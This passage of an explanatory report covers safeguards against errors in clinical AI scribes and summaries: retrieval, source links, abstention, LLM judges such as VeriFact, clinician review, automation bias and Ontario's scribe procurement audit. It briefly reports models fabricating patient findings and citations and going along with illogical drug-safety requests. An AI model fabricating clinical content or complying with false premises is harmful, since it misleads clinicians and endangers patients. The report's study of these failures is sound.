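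The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. It measures whether the texts are about similar things, but not whether the passage is true, current or about the right person. A search for the patient's allergies may rank a note about the mother's allergies highly because it uses the same words.

In a urology study that Heydari and Alavi summarise, a model with retrieval gave better answers than the same kind of model without it in 88.5% of cases. A small model with retrieval also outperformed a model roughly nine times its size that had no retrieval. The study had only 150 questions, and according to the study, the results depend on the quality of the source documents.

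Retrieval can fail in two ways. If the search misses the one letter about an allergy, the model writes as though the letter did not exist, and the output doesn't show that anything is missing. The model may also rely too heavily on a retrieved passage. Heydari and Alavi report on a system for medical images whose measured rate of over-reliance on retrieved text was 43% before its developers reduced it to 8%.

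### Links from each sentence to its source

A source link lets the clinician click on a sentence and see the part of the transcript or record it came from. The tool can prompt the model to cite its sources as it generates the draft, or search for matching passages afterward. The second method is riskier because the software may link to a passage that resembles the sentence but wasn't its source.

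Language models can also invent citations or attach real but irrelevant ones, as Heydari and Alavi note. Software can easily catch invented ones by checking that the quoted words appear in the source, but deciding whether those words support the sentence citing them takes judgement. For example, "The patient was worried about diabetes" may be a real quotation, but it doesn't support a diagnosis of diabetes.

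Source links make a draft quicker to check but not more accurate. They are most useful when the tool makes it obvious that a sentence has no link, but they don't help readers find information the draft has left out.

### Abstaining when support is weak

A tool can also leave a field blank, write "not recorded", or refuse to answer a question whose premise looks false. The urology system refused when asked about an invented disease.

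The threshold for abstaining works like the one for a sepsis alert. The tool should include a statement only if the probability that it is correct exceeds *H*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is now the benefit of including a true statement and *H* the harm of including a false one. If a false "no known drug allergies" does 99 times as much harm as a true one does good, the probability must exceed 99%. The threshold for a patient's occupation is much lower. This probability is hard to estimate. A sepsis model outputs a probability that the hospital can test against past cases, but a scribe's note doesn't include one. The model's own word probabilities are a poor substitute because they reflect how common a phrase is as well as how well the source supports it.

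Models also tend to comply with requests. Researchers at Mass General Brigham asked five models, three from OpenAI and two from Meta's Llama family, simple questions about drug safety. Their paper, *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, reports that the models went along with illogical requests and that targeted training made them better at refusing. Prompts can encourage a tool to abstain, but if the model has to be trained to do so, that is mostly up to the company that makes it.

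### Checking the draft claim by claim

The remaining safeguard is an LLM judge that compares the finished draft with its source and reports what it can't confirm. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most thoroughly tested of these systems, which checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's record.

VeriFact splits the summary into short statements that are each either true or false, and splits the record into facts in the same way. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 relevant facts, and the judge gives one of three verdicts. "Supported" means the record fully backs the statement, "not supported" means the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "not addressed" means the record doesn't mention it.

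One AI-written summary in the study described a 77-year-old with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split the summary into 30 statements and found 27 supported. It rejected the statement that doctors had intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock, since nurses had noted that the intubation was for a procedure. It also rejected a claimed history of heart muscle disease. The third unsupported statement, that the patient had arrived vomiting, appeared nowhere in the record.

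Splitting a summary into separate statements can introduce new errors. Another summary listed several tests and said they showed no sign of heart disease, lung disease or an infection around the eye. One of the resulting statements was that a heart ultrasound had found no eye infection, although that test isn't used to look for one.

The researchers compared VeriFact's verdicts with those of clinicians. Three clinicians labelled each of roughly 13,000 statements from 100 patients. In the preprint, the best version of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on 92.7% of sentences from AI-written summaries, while individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7%. In the final study, which Chung and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*, VeriFact's agreement with the combined verdict reached 93.2% (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%), according to Fox and colleagues.

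This is a strong result, but it doesn't mean the checker catches 93% of hallucinations. If 90% of the statements are supported, as in the bile duct summary, a checker that approved everything would agree with clinicians 90% of the time and catch no hallucinations. A hospital needs to know how many unsupported statements the checker flags, and how many supported ones it flags by mistake. Clinicians also found unsupported statements hard to judge. When at least one of the three marked a short claim in an AI-written summary as "not supported", their agreement was only 34%.

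*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that checks each fact in a medical answer against retrieved documents and corrects those it judges false. Its evaluation had a similar problem. All four physician raters agreed on 85% of the verdicts, but a standard measure of agreement beyond chance was only 0.16 out of 1 because nearly every verdict was correct.

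VeriFact's verdicts matched clinicians' less often for summaries that doctors had written, at about 79% even after the researchers merged the two negative verdicts. The doctors had known things that were not in the available notes. A checker like this should therefore run before the clinician edits the draft, or it will flag true statements that the clinician has added.

Judges are also fast. *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which a judge scored a record summary in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. At that speed, a judge inside the tool can finish checking a draft before the clinician opens it. A hospital could also use judges to monitor notes after they enter the record.

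The benefit of a filter depends partly on how much the AI invents. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested a filter on an AI agent that diagnosed simulated patients. The agent invented 728 patient statements and measurements, and the filter, a second model, blocked 532 (73%). The 196 that got through affected the diagnosis in 69.6% of cases. A modified agent invented 461, of which the filter blocked 80%, and the share of affected cases fell to 36.0%, mostly because there were fewer inventions to filter.

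### Asking the model to check itself

A cheaper option is to have the model review its own answer. Liao and colleagues tested this on five small open models, which anyone can download and run. The model answers a question about a discharge summary and then looks for the most serious error in its answer. If it finds none, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise, the system retrieves an example from a similar patient, asks the model for a corrected answer, and keeps the correction only if the model judges it no worse than the original.

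| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 48.1% | 50.4% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 76.9% | 85.9% | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 94.1% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.6% | 92.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 | 96.3% | 98.0% | 1.7 |

The gains for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen2.5 were statistically significant. BioMistral often couldn't do the task and responded to a request for criticism with unrelated medical facts. The figures are probably a little high because they show each model's best result, and because GPT-4o graded the answers, with a correction based on only 100 that people had checked.

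The researchers also tried replacing self-review with examples of correct answers and of hallucinated answers with corrections. This helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy. Seeing other mistakes apparently doesn't help a model find its own. Self-review works better because it identifies a particular error, but a model that misread the record once may well misread it again.

### Why judges miss omissions

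All of these checks start from text in the draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the three-scribe audit, tested whether LLM judges can also notice what a note leaves out. The test used 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a clean note and a copy with one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202.

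They then tested eight simple judge designs. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also looked for missing information. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, where 50% is chance. The rates were 79% to 94% for added or altered content and 50% to 63% for omissions.

Detecting omissions is even harder in actual use, where the tool has no complete version of the note for comparison. The best design that produced scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Designs that classified notes as complete or incomplete flagged more of the notes with omissions, about 42% at best, but also flagged 32% of the notes without them.

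According to the researchers, omissions are harder to detect because they leave no text to examine. The judge can check an invented allergy against the transcript, but it has nothing specific to look up when asked whether anything is missing. Asking eight times, rewording the prompt and having software optimise the wording all failed to produce a usable detector. More time to reason improved detection of both omissions and added content, so the gap between them remained.

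Splitting the open question of what a note omits into a closed question about each fact improved detection. The system first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and grades how serious omitting each one would be. It then checks whether the note contains each fact, and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. This caught 24.6% of notes with an omission, and 39.7% of those missing something critical, while flagging 2.7% of clean notes. A single long prompt with the same procedure and time to reason caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2% of clean notes. The prompt cost under five cents a note but returned only a score, whereas the longer system identified the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

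Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the flawed notes. Both methods missed almost all cases where a fact was missing from its proper place in the note but mentioned elsewhere, such as an examination finding that was left out even though the conclusion relied on it. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases, and the longer system caught none.

The cut-off also failed on real scribe output. The prompt's rule was to flag any note that scored below 10 out of 10, which would have flagged 44% of the commercial notes with no verified error. A hospital would have to reset the threshold using its own notes. Another objection is that the detector had an advantage because it lists facts, and the researchers built their test notes by listing facts. They answer that a separate recipe with its own prompts did about as well on the paired comparison.

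In a related approach, clinicians write the list. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, physicians choose the key facts for each case, and several models vote on whether a summary includes them. Chance-corrected agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 0.81 for the models and 0.67 for a single physician. But someone has to write a list for every patient, so the method suits a set of test cases much better than daily use.

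### "No known drug allergies"

An example shows how these safeguards work together. A patient arrives with pneumonia, and the AI summary of the chart includes the line "No known drug allergies". In the first version of the case, the chart's allergy field is empty and no note mentions allergies. In the second, a clerk entered "No known drug allergies" in the record, although the patient had a severe reaction to penicillin as a child.

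| Safeguard | The record is silent | The record is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Can tell the model to write "allergies not recorded" | Tells the model to report the entry, which it does |
| Patient's record | Helps if the software passes on that the field is empty | Supplies the error |
| Retrieval | Finds nothing, or a passage about someone else | Finds the false entry, and perhaps an old letter that contradicts it |
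| Source link | Has nothing genuine to point to | Points to the false entry |
| Abstention | Replaces the claim with "allergies not recorded" | Sees no reason to abstain |
| LLM judge | Should reject the claim | Marks the claim as supported |

A record that doesn't mention allergies is the easier case, because several safeguards could catch the statement "no known allergies." But each may treat the missing information as evidence that the patient has none. An allergy heading can prompt the tool to write the phrase, and a lenient judge may accept it because nothing in the record contradicts it. The phrase could be literally true even if nobody has asked about allergies, but a clinician will assume that somebody did. The judge therefore needs an explicit rule that an empty field is not evidence of no allergy.

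When the record is wrong, the safeguards make matters slightly worse, because the incorrect sentence now has a source link and a judge's approval, both of which correctly show that it matches the record. VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, and Chung and colleagues warn that errors can survive in old documents after someone corrects them in newer ones. An old letter about the penicillin reaction would help, but only if the search finds it and the tool shows the conflict instead of picking one version. Without such a letter, the error will remain until somebody asks the patient.

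### Fewer inventions, more omissions

Deleting doubtful text can be a mistake. If a patient's record doesn't mention allergies and the tool removes the allergy line from its summary, the summary no longer contains a false statement, but the reader may not notice that allergy information is missing. Replacing the line with "Allergies not recorded" is safer because it keeps the gap visible.

Deleting every flagged statement can remove true information even when the checker is fairly good. Suppose a draft has 30 statements, one of them invented, and the checker catches 80% of inventions but also flags 5% of true statements. Deleting everything flagged would remove an average of 0.8 inventions and 1.45 true statements per note, and one of those true statements could be the reason for the visit. If the tool highlights flagged statements instead, it removes nothing, and the clinician has about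 two statements to check per note.

A prompt that demands a complete note makes the model more likely to fill every heading, even when the source has nothing to put there. When Fox and colleagues widened their omission detector to cover less serious facts, it caught 59.0% of notes with an omission instead of 24.6%, but it also flagged 35.7% of notes without one. A tool that acted on every flag would lengthen good notes, and each added sentence could introduce an error.

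Moving a threshold reduces either hallucinations or omissions at the expense of the other, but a better model, prompt or source of information can reduce both. Some of the prompt changes that Asgari and colleagues tested did so. When a vendor reports that a new version hallucinates less, the hospital should ask whether omissions increased, because a scribe can hallucinate less just by writing less.

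### What a hospital can set and what only the vendor can

A hospital that buys a finished product can switch off optional functions, such as suggested diagnoses, and choose the note templates. It can usually decide which parts of the record the tool receives, and it is responsible for keeping those parts accurate. It may also be able to choose which guidelines a chat tool searches. Some products accept local instructions, so a hospital could add a one-line warning or require the tool to write "not recorded" in empty fields.

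The vendor controls the choice of model, the built-in instructions, the search method and any extra training that teaches the model to abstain. Source links also depend on the vendor, because the product has to keep track of where each sentence came from. The vendor controls any judge that runs before the draft appears, too, including its threshold and whether it deletes or highlights what it flags. Instructions the hospital adds can conflict with built-in ones it can't see, so even a sensible addition needs testing.

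A hospital with technical staff can also check drafts itself. VeriFact runs on freely available models and a single computer with four graphics processors, and Liao and colleagues used one high-end consumer graphics card. Either method could check a commercial tool's drafts if the contract gives the hospital access to the drafts and their sources. For a scribe, that means keeping the transcript at least until the check is finished.

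## Review by the clinician who signs

Nearly every deployer relies on a clinician to read the AI's draft, correct it and sign it. Technical checks miss many errors, especially omissions, and apart from the patient, the clinician is often the only person who heard the conversation. The step was also easy to introduce, because clinicians already signed their notes. Regulators rely on it too. Fox and colleagues point out that the MHRA's decision to leave ordinary scribes outside device law depends on the clinician's review.

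Users take a similar view. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered their scribe safe as long as someone reviewed each note before submitting it. GPs interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice* had to adjust nearly every summary, and almost all had to type the physical examination themselves. One GP kept taking his own notes because he couldn't rely on the tool.

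Review works only if the clinician can find the errors and actually looks for them. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, conclude that published studies of scribes establish neither, because they have mostly measured time and workload. The best evidence on review therefore comes from simulations and from studies of other kinds of AI drafts.

### What the reader has to do

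The reader can catch invented content by asking whether what each sentence describes actually happened. Altered details need a more exact comparison. A doctor who remembers only that they prescribed paracetamol will accept a note with half the dose, so they have to check the dose itself, along with dates, negatives and which family member had the disease.

To catch an omission, the reader has to start from the consultation, because the note alone can't show what was left out. Suppose two patients have the same chest infection. One mentions a severe reaction to penicillin, while the other has no allergies and the subject never comes up. If the scribe leaves out the reaction, it could write the same note for both, and someone who sees only the notes couldn't tell that the first patient's is dangerously incomplete. Some omissions leave a clue, such as a treatment plan with no diagnosis, but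 the reader still needs another source to fill the gap.

Clinicians usually check a scribe's note against their memory of the visit, which is a good reason to sign it straight afterwards. A GP who signs 26 notes at the end of the day has to remember which patient mentioned what. To check a chart summary, the doctor has to open the underlying records, which they may never have read.

### Automation bias

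Even a clinician who knows what to check may trust the machine and skip the check. Researchers first described this automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In the clearest experiment in that review, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

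| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't transfer directly to clinical notes, because rating an image differs from checking a text against a conversation. The review suggests that fluent, confident language could strengthen the bias, though none of the studies it found had tested this.

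Fox and colleagues report that delegates at an MHRA workshop described a "reliance bias", in which clinicians check a product's output less as it proves reliable. Halving a scribe's errors may therefore not halve the errors in signed notes.

### Drafted messages with planted errors

In a 2025 simulation described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, Biro and colleagues tested how well 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the replies contained significant errors. One misspelled a drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

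At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Because the researchers knew where the errors were, they could measure how many the doctors missed, which studies of everyday use can rarely do. But the study included only four errors and 20 doctors, and no real patient was at risk. Doctors might take more care over real messages, or less if answering them between appointments.

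In their paper on LLM judges, Fox and colleagues note that the doctors in this simulation caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Omissions may still be harder to find in a scribe's note. The missing warnings in the simulation were about symptoms the patient had reported in a short message, which a doctor can reread in seconds. A consultation is much longer, and the doctor who signs the note may have no transcript to reread. The doctors also missed most errors of both kinds, so the result doesn't show that review protects well against omissions.

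### Hospital summaries at NYU Langone

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested review on summaries of 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone Health in New York. Their blinded quality improvement study is sometimes called a trial, but it did not randomise patients or doctors to use the tool. Each stay had one summary written by the patient's own clinicians and another generated by AI.

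Ten residents (doctors in training) edited the summaries without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. Eight senior doctors then compared pairs of edited summaries, with two doctors judging each pair.

The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text on average, compared with 44.8% of the physicians' text. The edited AI summaries were also more complete. But the senior doctors judged the physician's version freer of invented or erroneous content in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. In 43 of the 52, they rated the physician's version only slightly better, so most of the remaining errors were probably minor. The researchers did not assess how much harm those errors could cause.

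Light editing can mean that a draft was good or that nobody examined it closely, and here both may be true. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a low editing rate as proof of accuracy. Nobody counted the errors in the summaries before the residents edited them, so the study can't show what share of the errors the residents caught.

The researchers acknowledge that the short time limits may have let more errors through, and that the residents may have recognised the AI's style. The tool also relied on 2023 models that could not process a whole record at once, so it had to summarise summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround, but it is still a problem when a tired doctor has three minutes to check a fluent summary.

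### What GPs notice in everyday use

Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025 for *Ambient AI in primary care*. Only 141 used an AI scribe, and 86% of those used the same product, Heidi Health. Of the 141 users, 45 (32%) said they saw errors often or always. Most considered the errors insignificant to moderate, but 14% rated them significant to critical. About 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always.

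These figures don't measure how often scribes make errors or what share of them GPs catch, because GPs can report only the errors they noticed. A GP who never sees a mistake may have an excellent scribe or may not be reading its notes. The respondents also volunteered through a doctors' website and may be keener on technology than most GPs. The survey is more useful for showing where to take extra care. Users reported more errors when several people were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex history (35%) and when the patient's first language was not English (31%).

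The most encouraging result on review comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But notes written by AI scribes may be harder to check, because a language model's errors tend to fit the sentence, while speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in context.

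### The false diagnosis that a reviewer had spotted

In one NHS case, the reviewer noticed an error in an AI summary, but the error still reached the patient. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes the London patient whose record mentioned the fictitious "Health Hospital". He was a healthy man in his mid-twenties who had gone to hospital for severe tonsillitis. The AI summary instead described chest pain and breathlessness, with probable angina from heart disease. It also included type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses.

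The patient then received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them looked through his records and found the AI summaries.

An NHS representative said that a member of staff who summarised documents had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The representative called it "a one-off case of human error" and said that a human had to review every document before it was filed. Another NHS worker replied that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

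Both explanations are partly right, because the software created the false diagnosis and a person let it into the record. Nobody has published how often this happens, so the case may or may not be a one-off. A better reader wouldn't have prevented it, since the reader had already found the error. The software could help by discarding a draft once someone starts to correct it, or by showing the final version again before filing.

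### How many errors get through

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose a hospital generates *N* drafts, a share *f* of them contain a failure, and reviewers fully correct a share *c* of the faulty ones. The number of notes signed with a failure is then

$$N \times f \times (1-c)$$

At the 31.3% failure rate from the three-scribe audit, 313 of every 1,000 drafts contain a failure. If reviewers correct 70% of those drafts, clinicians will sign about 94 notes that still contain a failure, or nearly one in ten.

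| Faulty drafts that reviewers correct | Notes signed with a failure, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 31 |
| 70% | 94 |
| 35% | 203 |

The 70% is an assumption, because nobody has measured the true figure for scribes. Doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues caught each error at most 35% of the time, and a 35% catch rate would leave about 203 faulty notes. However, the simulation used messages, and a doctor who has just seen the patient may do better.

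The result also depends on whether the 70% applies to whole notes or to single errors. If a reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each error independently, they will fully correct a draft with three errors only 34% of the time (0.7³). The total would then exceed 94 because some drafts contain several errors.

The same formula shows how reliance bias could cancel an improvement in the tool. If a new version cuts faulty drafts from 30% to 15%, but clinicians correct 40% of those drafts instead of 70% because they trust it more, the share of signed notes containing a failure stays at 9%.

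### When checking cancels the time saved

More checking should catch more errors, but hospitals buy these tools largely to save time. Rotenstein and colleagues studied 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted scribes. Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. For a clinician with 20 visits in that time, the saving per visit is

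$$\frac{16.0 \times 60}{20} = 48 \text{ seconds}$$

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a larger saving of 72.6 seconds per patient. NYU research reported in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* found a saving of only about 20 seconds for drafted messages. These figures presumably already account for any time clinicians spent on review, so an equal amount of extra checking would cancel the saving.

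The AI summaries at NYU Langone averaged 282 words, which takes about 70 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. One additional careful reading of a note that long would take longer than the 48 seconds the scribe saved. Checking against a full transcript takes far longer. A 15-minute consultation at 150 words a minute produces 2,250 words, or more than nine minutes of reading, so the 16 minutes saved in a day would be enough for fewer than two such checks.

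Extra checking may still be worthwhile. Suppose clinicians spent the whole 48 seconds on every note, and this raised the share of faulty drafts they corrected from 70% to 85%. Over 1,000 notes, they would spend about 13 hours and prevent 47 faulty notes, which is roughly 17 minutes per faulty note prevented. That time seems worth spending to catch a missing allergy but not to correct the date a cough started, which is a reason to concentrate on the most dangerous parts of the note.

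Raka and colleagues report that resident physicians in the same five-centre study saved 94 minutes per eight hours in the health record, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all adopters. Residents therefore have much more time to check notes, but less experience of what a good one should contain.

In some settings, clinicians may already spend as much time reviewing AI output as it saves them. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that scribes reduced documentation from 36.3% to 11.2% of a simulated visit, but the visits were not significantly shorter overall. Doctors may spend longer editing an AI-drafted message than writing one themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports on an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations. *A scoping review of studies on secure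 messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians needed to edit nearly all drafted replies and that time savings were inconsistent.

Clinicians' impressions are not a reliable guide to how much time AI saves. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a small pilot in which doctors reported much less burnout, but the time saved was modest compared with the effort they felt they had saved. Less effort is a benefit, but a hospital can't assume it leaves time for checking.

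### Ways to make review work better

Attestation is a recorded confirmation by a clinician that they have checked an AI-generated text. It shows who accepted the text and when, but a ticked box doesn't show that anyone read it. Pan and colleagues recommend free-text fields that require clinical specifics, so that clinicians can't just enter a stock phrase, and reserving mandatory pauses for high-risk decisions. They have not tested these measures, and Small and colleagues say that research is still needed on whether attestation or warnings about hallucination improve documentation.

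A more demanding version could also help catch omissions. Before showing the draft, the software could require the clinician to enter the diagnosis, any new drugs and the allergy status, then compare these entries with the note. The entries would then be based on the consultation rather than the draft. This is also untested, and it would take some of those 48 seconds.

Highlighting directs the reader to the places where errors are most common or most harmful. For scribe notes, Fox and colleagues recommend five checks:

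- whether the allergies, drugs and doses match what people said
- whether the visit could have included the examination in the note
- whether anyone established the patient's name and sex, if the record doesn't supply them
- whether the note contains the diagnosis the clinician gave the patient
- whether the note lists proposed tests or prescriptions as already done

The last check is easy to underrate. Two groups of errors of this kind accounted for 46 findings in the audit, 44 of them critical. The audit is decent evidence about where errors occur, but it did not measure whether clinicians catch them at signing or whether highlighting helps. Highlighting could make readers skim the unhighlighted text.

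After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note, according to Becker's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The study therefore can't show whether the links reduce errors. The hospital also planned a randomised trial of the summary tool's effects on note quality and charting time.

Training has a similar gap between proposals and evidence. Raka and colleagues want trainees to correct notes with planted errors after simulated visits, and to compare how many errors they think they caught with how many they actually caught. Trainees would also write some notes without AI, so they learn to decide what matters before they edit an AI draft. The researchers say their programme still needs testing. In May 2026 they looked at the public materials of 25 leading US medical schools and found none with a curriculum that explicitly covered AI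 scribes. The mammography experiment suggests that expertise will reduce automation bias but not remove it.

Keeping the audio would let a clinician check what somebody said and let a hospital investigate a complaint. It is less useful for routine review, since replaying a 15-minute visit takes 15 minutes. O'Kane and colleagues found no common practice on keeping recordings, and they prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. In one study they describe, 81.6% of patients consented to a scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did after a fuller one that covered data storage and corporate involvement. Some said they would censor what they told the doctor. Keeping the recording or transcript for a short, fixed period after signing would be a reasonable compromise, but there is no evidence on how many errors it would catch.

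Patients can review notes too. They were in the room, know their own history and may notice that the note omits something the doctor has forgotten. Blease and colleagues cite US research in which one in five patients who read their notes reported a mistake, and 40% of those considered it serious. That research dates from 2020, before AI scribes were common, so it doesn't measure how well patients would check AI notes. Many patients never read their notes or can't judge the medical terms. Patients also usually see a note after the clinician has signed it, when someone may already have acted on the error.

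### Who is responsible for a signed note

In the UK and Australia, the clinician is responsible for the accuracy of the record, and Blease and colleagues state that using an AI scribe does not change this. The clinician who signs remains liable for what the record contains, though NHS England warns that the hospital may be liable too. Half of the GPs in the survey were slightly concerned about the legal risks of scribes, and only 9% were very or extremely concerned.

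The main objection is that the signature puts the risk on the person least able to control it. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) points out that clinicians are legally responsible for the note while vendors control the system's design, updates and data handling. A doctor at a large hospital usually doesn't choose the scribe, can't see its instructions and may not know it changed last week. The hospital also decides how many patients the doctor sees, which limits the time left to read notes. If the doctor misses an invented allergy at the end of a full clinic, all of these decisions contributed to the error.

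Clinicians have always answered for their notes, even when a secretary typed them or software transcribed them. A doctor doesn't need to understand how an AI scribe works to see that it has recorded an examination they never performed. Somebody has to vouch for the record, and the person who saw the patient is the obvious choice. If clinicians could blame the software for errors in notes they signed, they would have less reason to read the drafts.

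This is a good argument for keeping the signature, but a weaker one for making the clinician bear all the consequences of a mistake. A doctor may learn to recognise a secretary's usual mistakes, but an AI scribe's mistakes can change with each update. The evidence on automation bias also suggests that even conscientious doctors with strong reasons to be careful will miss some errors.

Pan and colleagues propose dividing accountability by who controls what. Physicians would answer for their judgement in each case, hospitals for local testing, workflow and monitoring, and developers for the model's design and known limitations. A doctor who signed a note without opening it would be at fault, but if many careful doctors missed the same error after an update, the hospital and the developer would bear more of the responsibility. The proposal is not law, and it would be hard to apply to a single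 missed error because the record of a signature rarely shows how carefully the doctor read the note or how much time they had.

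## Testing a tool before buying it or switching it on

A hospital has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract, and testing is easiest before staff depend on the tool. The Canadian province of Ontario had both advantages when it chose AI scribes for its doctors, yet it approved 20 vendors whose test notes all contained errors.

### Ontario's purchase of AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, created a list of approved AI scribe vendors in consultation with the Ministry of Health and two health bodies, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. Clinics and hospitals have been able to buy from the list since April 2025, but they can also buy a scribe elsewhere. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) describes how vendors got onto the list.

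In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Vendors that did so moved to a second stage, where evaluators scored them out of 530 points.

Only one of the 51 scored requirements tested the notes themselves. Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes offline, with no evaluator present, and submitted the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether each note was accurate and complete. The vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. The audit describes this as a risk and does not allege that any vendor did it.

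| Problem in the test notes | Approved vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key mental-health details missing from at least one note | 17 |
| Mental-health details missing, at least in part, from both notes | 6 |

The invented content included referrals for therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recordings. The audit lists wrong drugs separately from hallucinations, but this report treats them as hallucinations too, so at least 12 of the 20 scribes produced hallucinations. The last two rows imply that 23 of the 40 notes left out mental-health details.

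The Auditor General's staff read the comments the evaluators wrote during the selection and did not run these tests themselves. So the province's own reviewers had already noticed the wrong drugs, and the vendors passed anyway because accuracy counted for so little in the score.

### Twenty points out of 530

| Criterion | Maximum | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
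| Privacy and legal controls, excluding bias | 120 | 83 |
| System security, including outside reports | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the province's contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

The pass mark was 371 points, and no criterion in this stage had a minimum. A vendor with zero for accuracy, security and bias could still reach

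$$530 - 20 - 93 - 10 = 407$$

and win approval. That is an extreme case, since such a vendor would need 91% of the remaining points. A likelier one is a vendor that is ordinary in every respect except its notes. The average approved vendor scored 405, so with zero for accuracy it would have scored 393 and passed comfortably.

The largest criterion, presence in Ontario, covered things like local partnerships and the location of a vendor's headquarters. It was worth 159 points, exactly the gap between the pass mark and a perfect score. A vendor with no ties to the province therefore needed full marks on everything else to pass, while one with worthless notes could lose another 139 points and still pass. There are reasons to prefer a local supplier, but they don't make up for notes that record the wrong drug.

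The audit made five recommendations to Supply Ontario.

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's response |
|---|---|
| Give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight | Disagrees |
| Set minimum scores for them | Agrees, for future AI purchases |
| Follow good practice elsewhere, and make scribes require users to confirm that they reviewed the note | Agrees; will study with vendors whether confirmation is feasible |
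| Obtain outside security reports every year | Agrees; already in current scribe contracts |
| Require evidence of bias testing, or test for bias itself | Agrees; will require vendors' results |
| Require live demonstrations | Agrees; "will consider" them |

(The first two rows are parts of a single recommendation.) Supply Ontario defended its weights by saying that the mandatory first stage also covered these subjects. This defence is weak on accuracy, because vendors passed the first stage by declaring that they complied.

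Minimum scores matter more than weights. A zero on accuracy would rule out a bid by weight alone only if accuracy were worth more than 159 points, or 30% of the total. A minimum score for accuracy would rule out that bid at any weight. But Supply Ontario said in its response that the minimums are meant to emphasise security and privacy controls, and it didn't mention accuracy.

The audit also cited England's Class I registration rule as an example, although the rule never involved outside testing of the notes and no longer applies to ordinary scribes.

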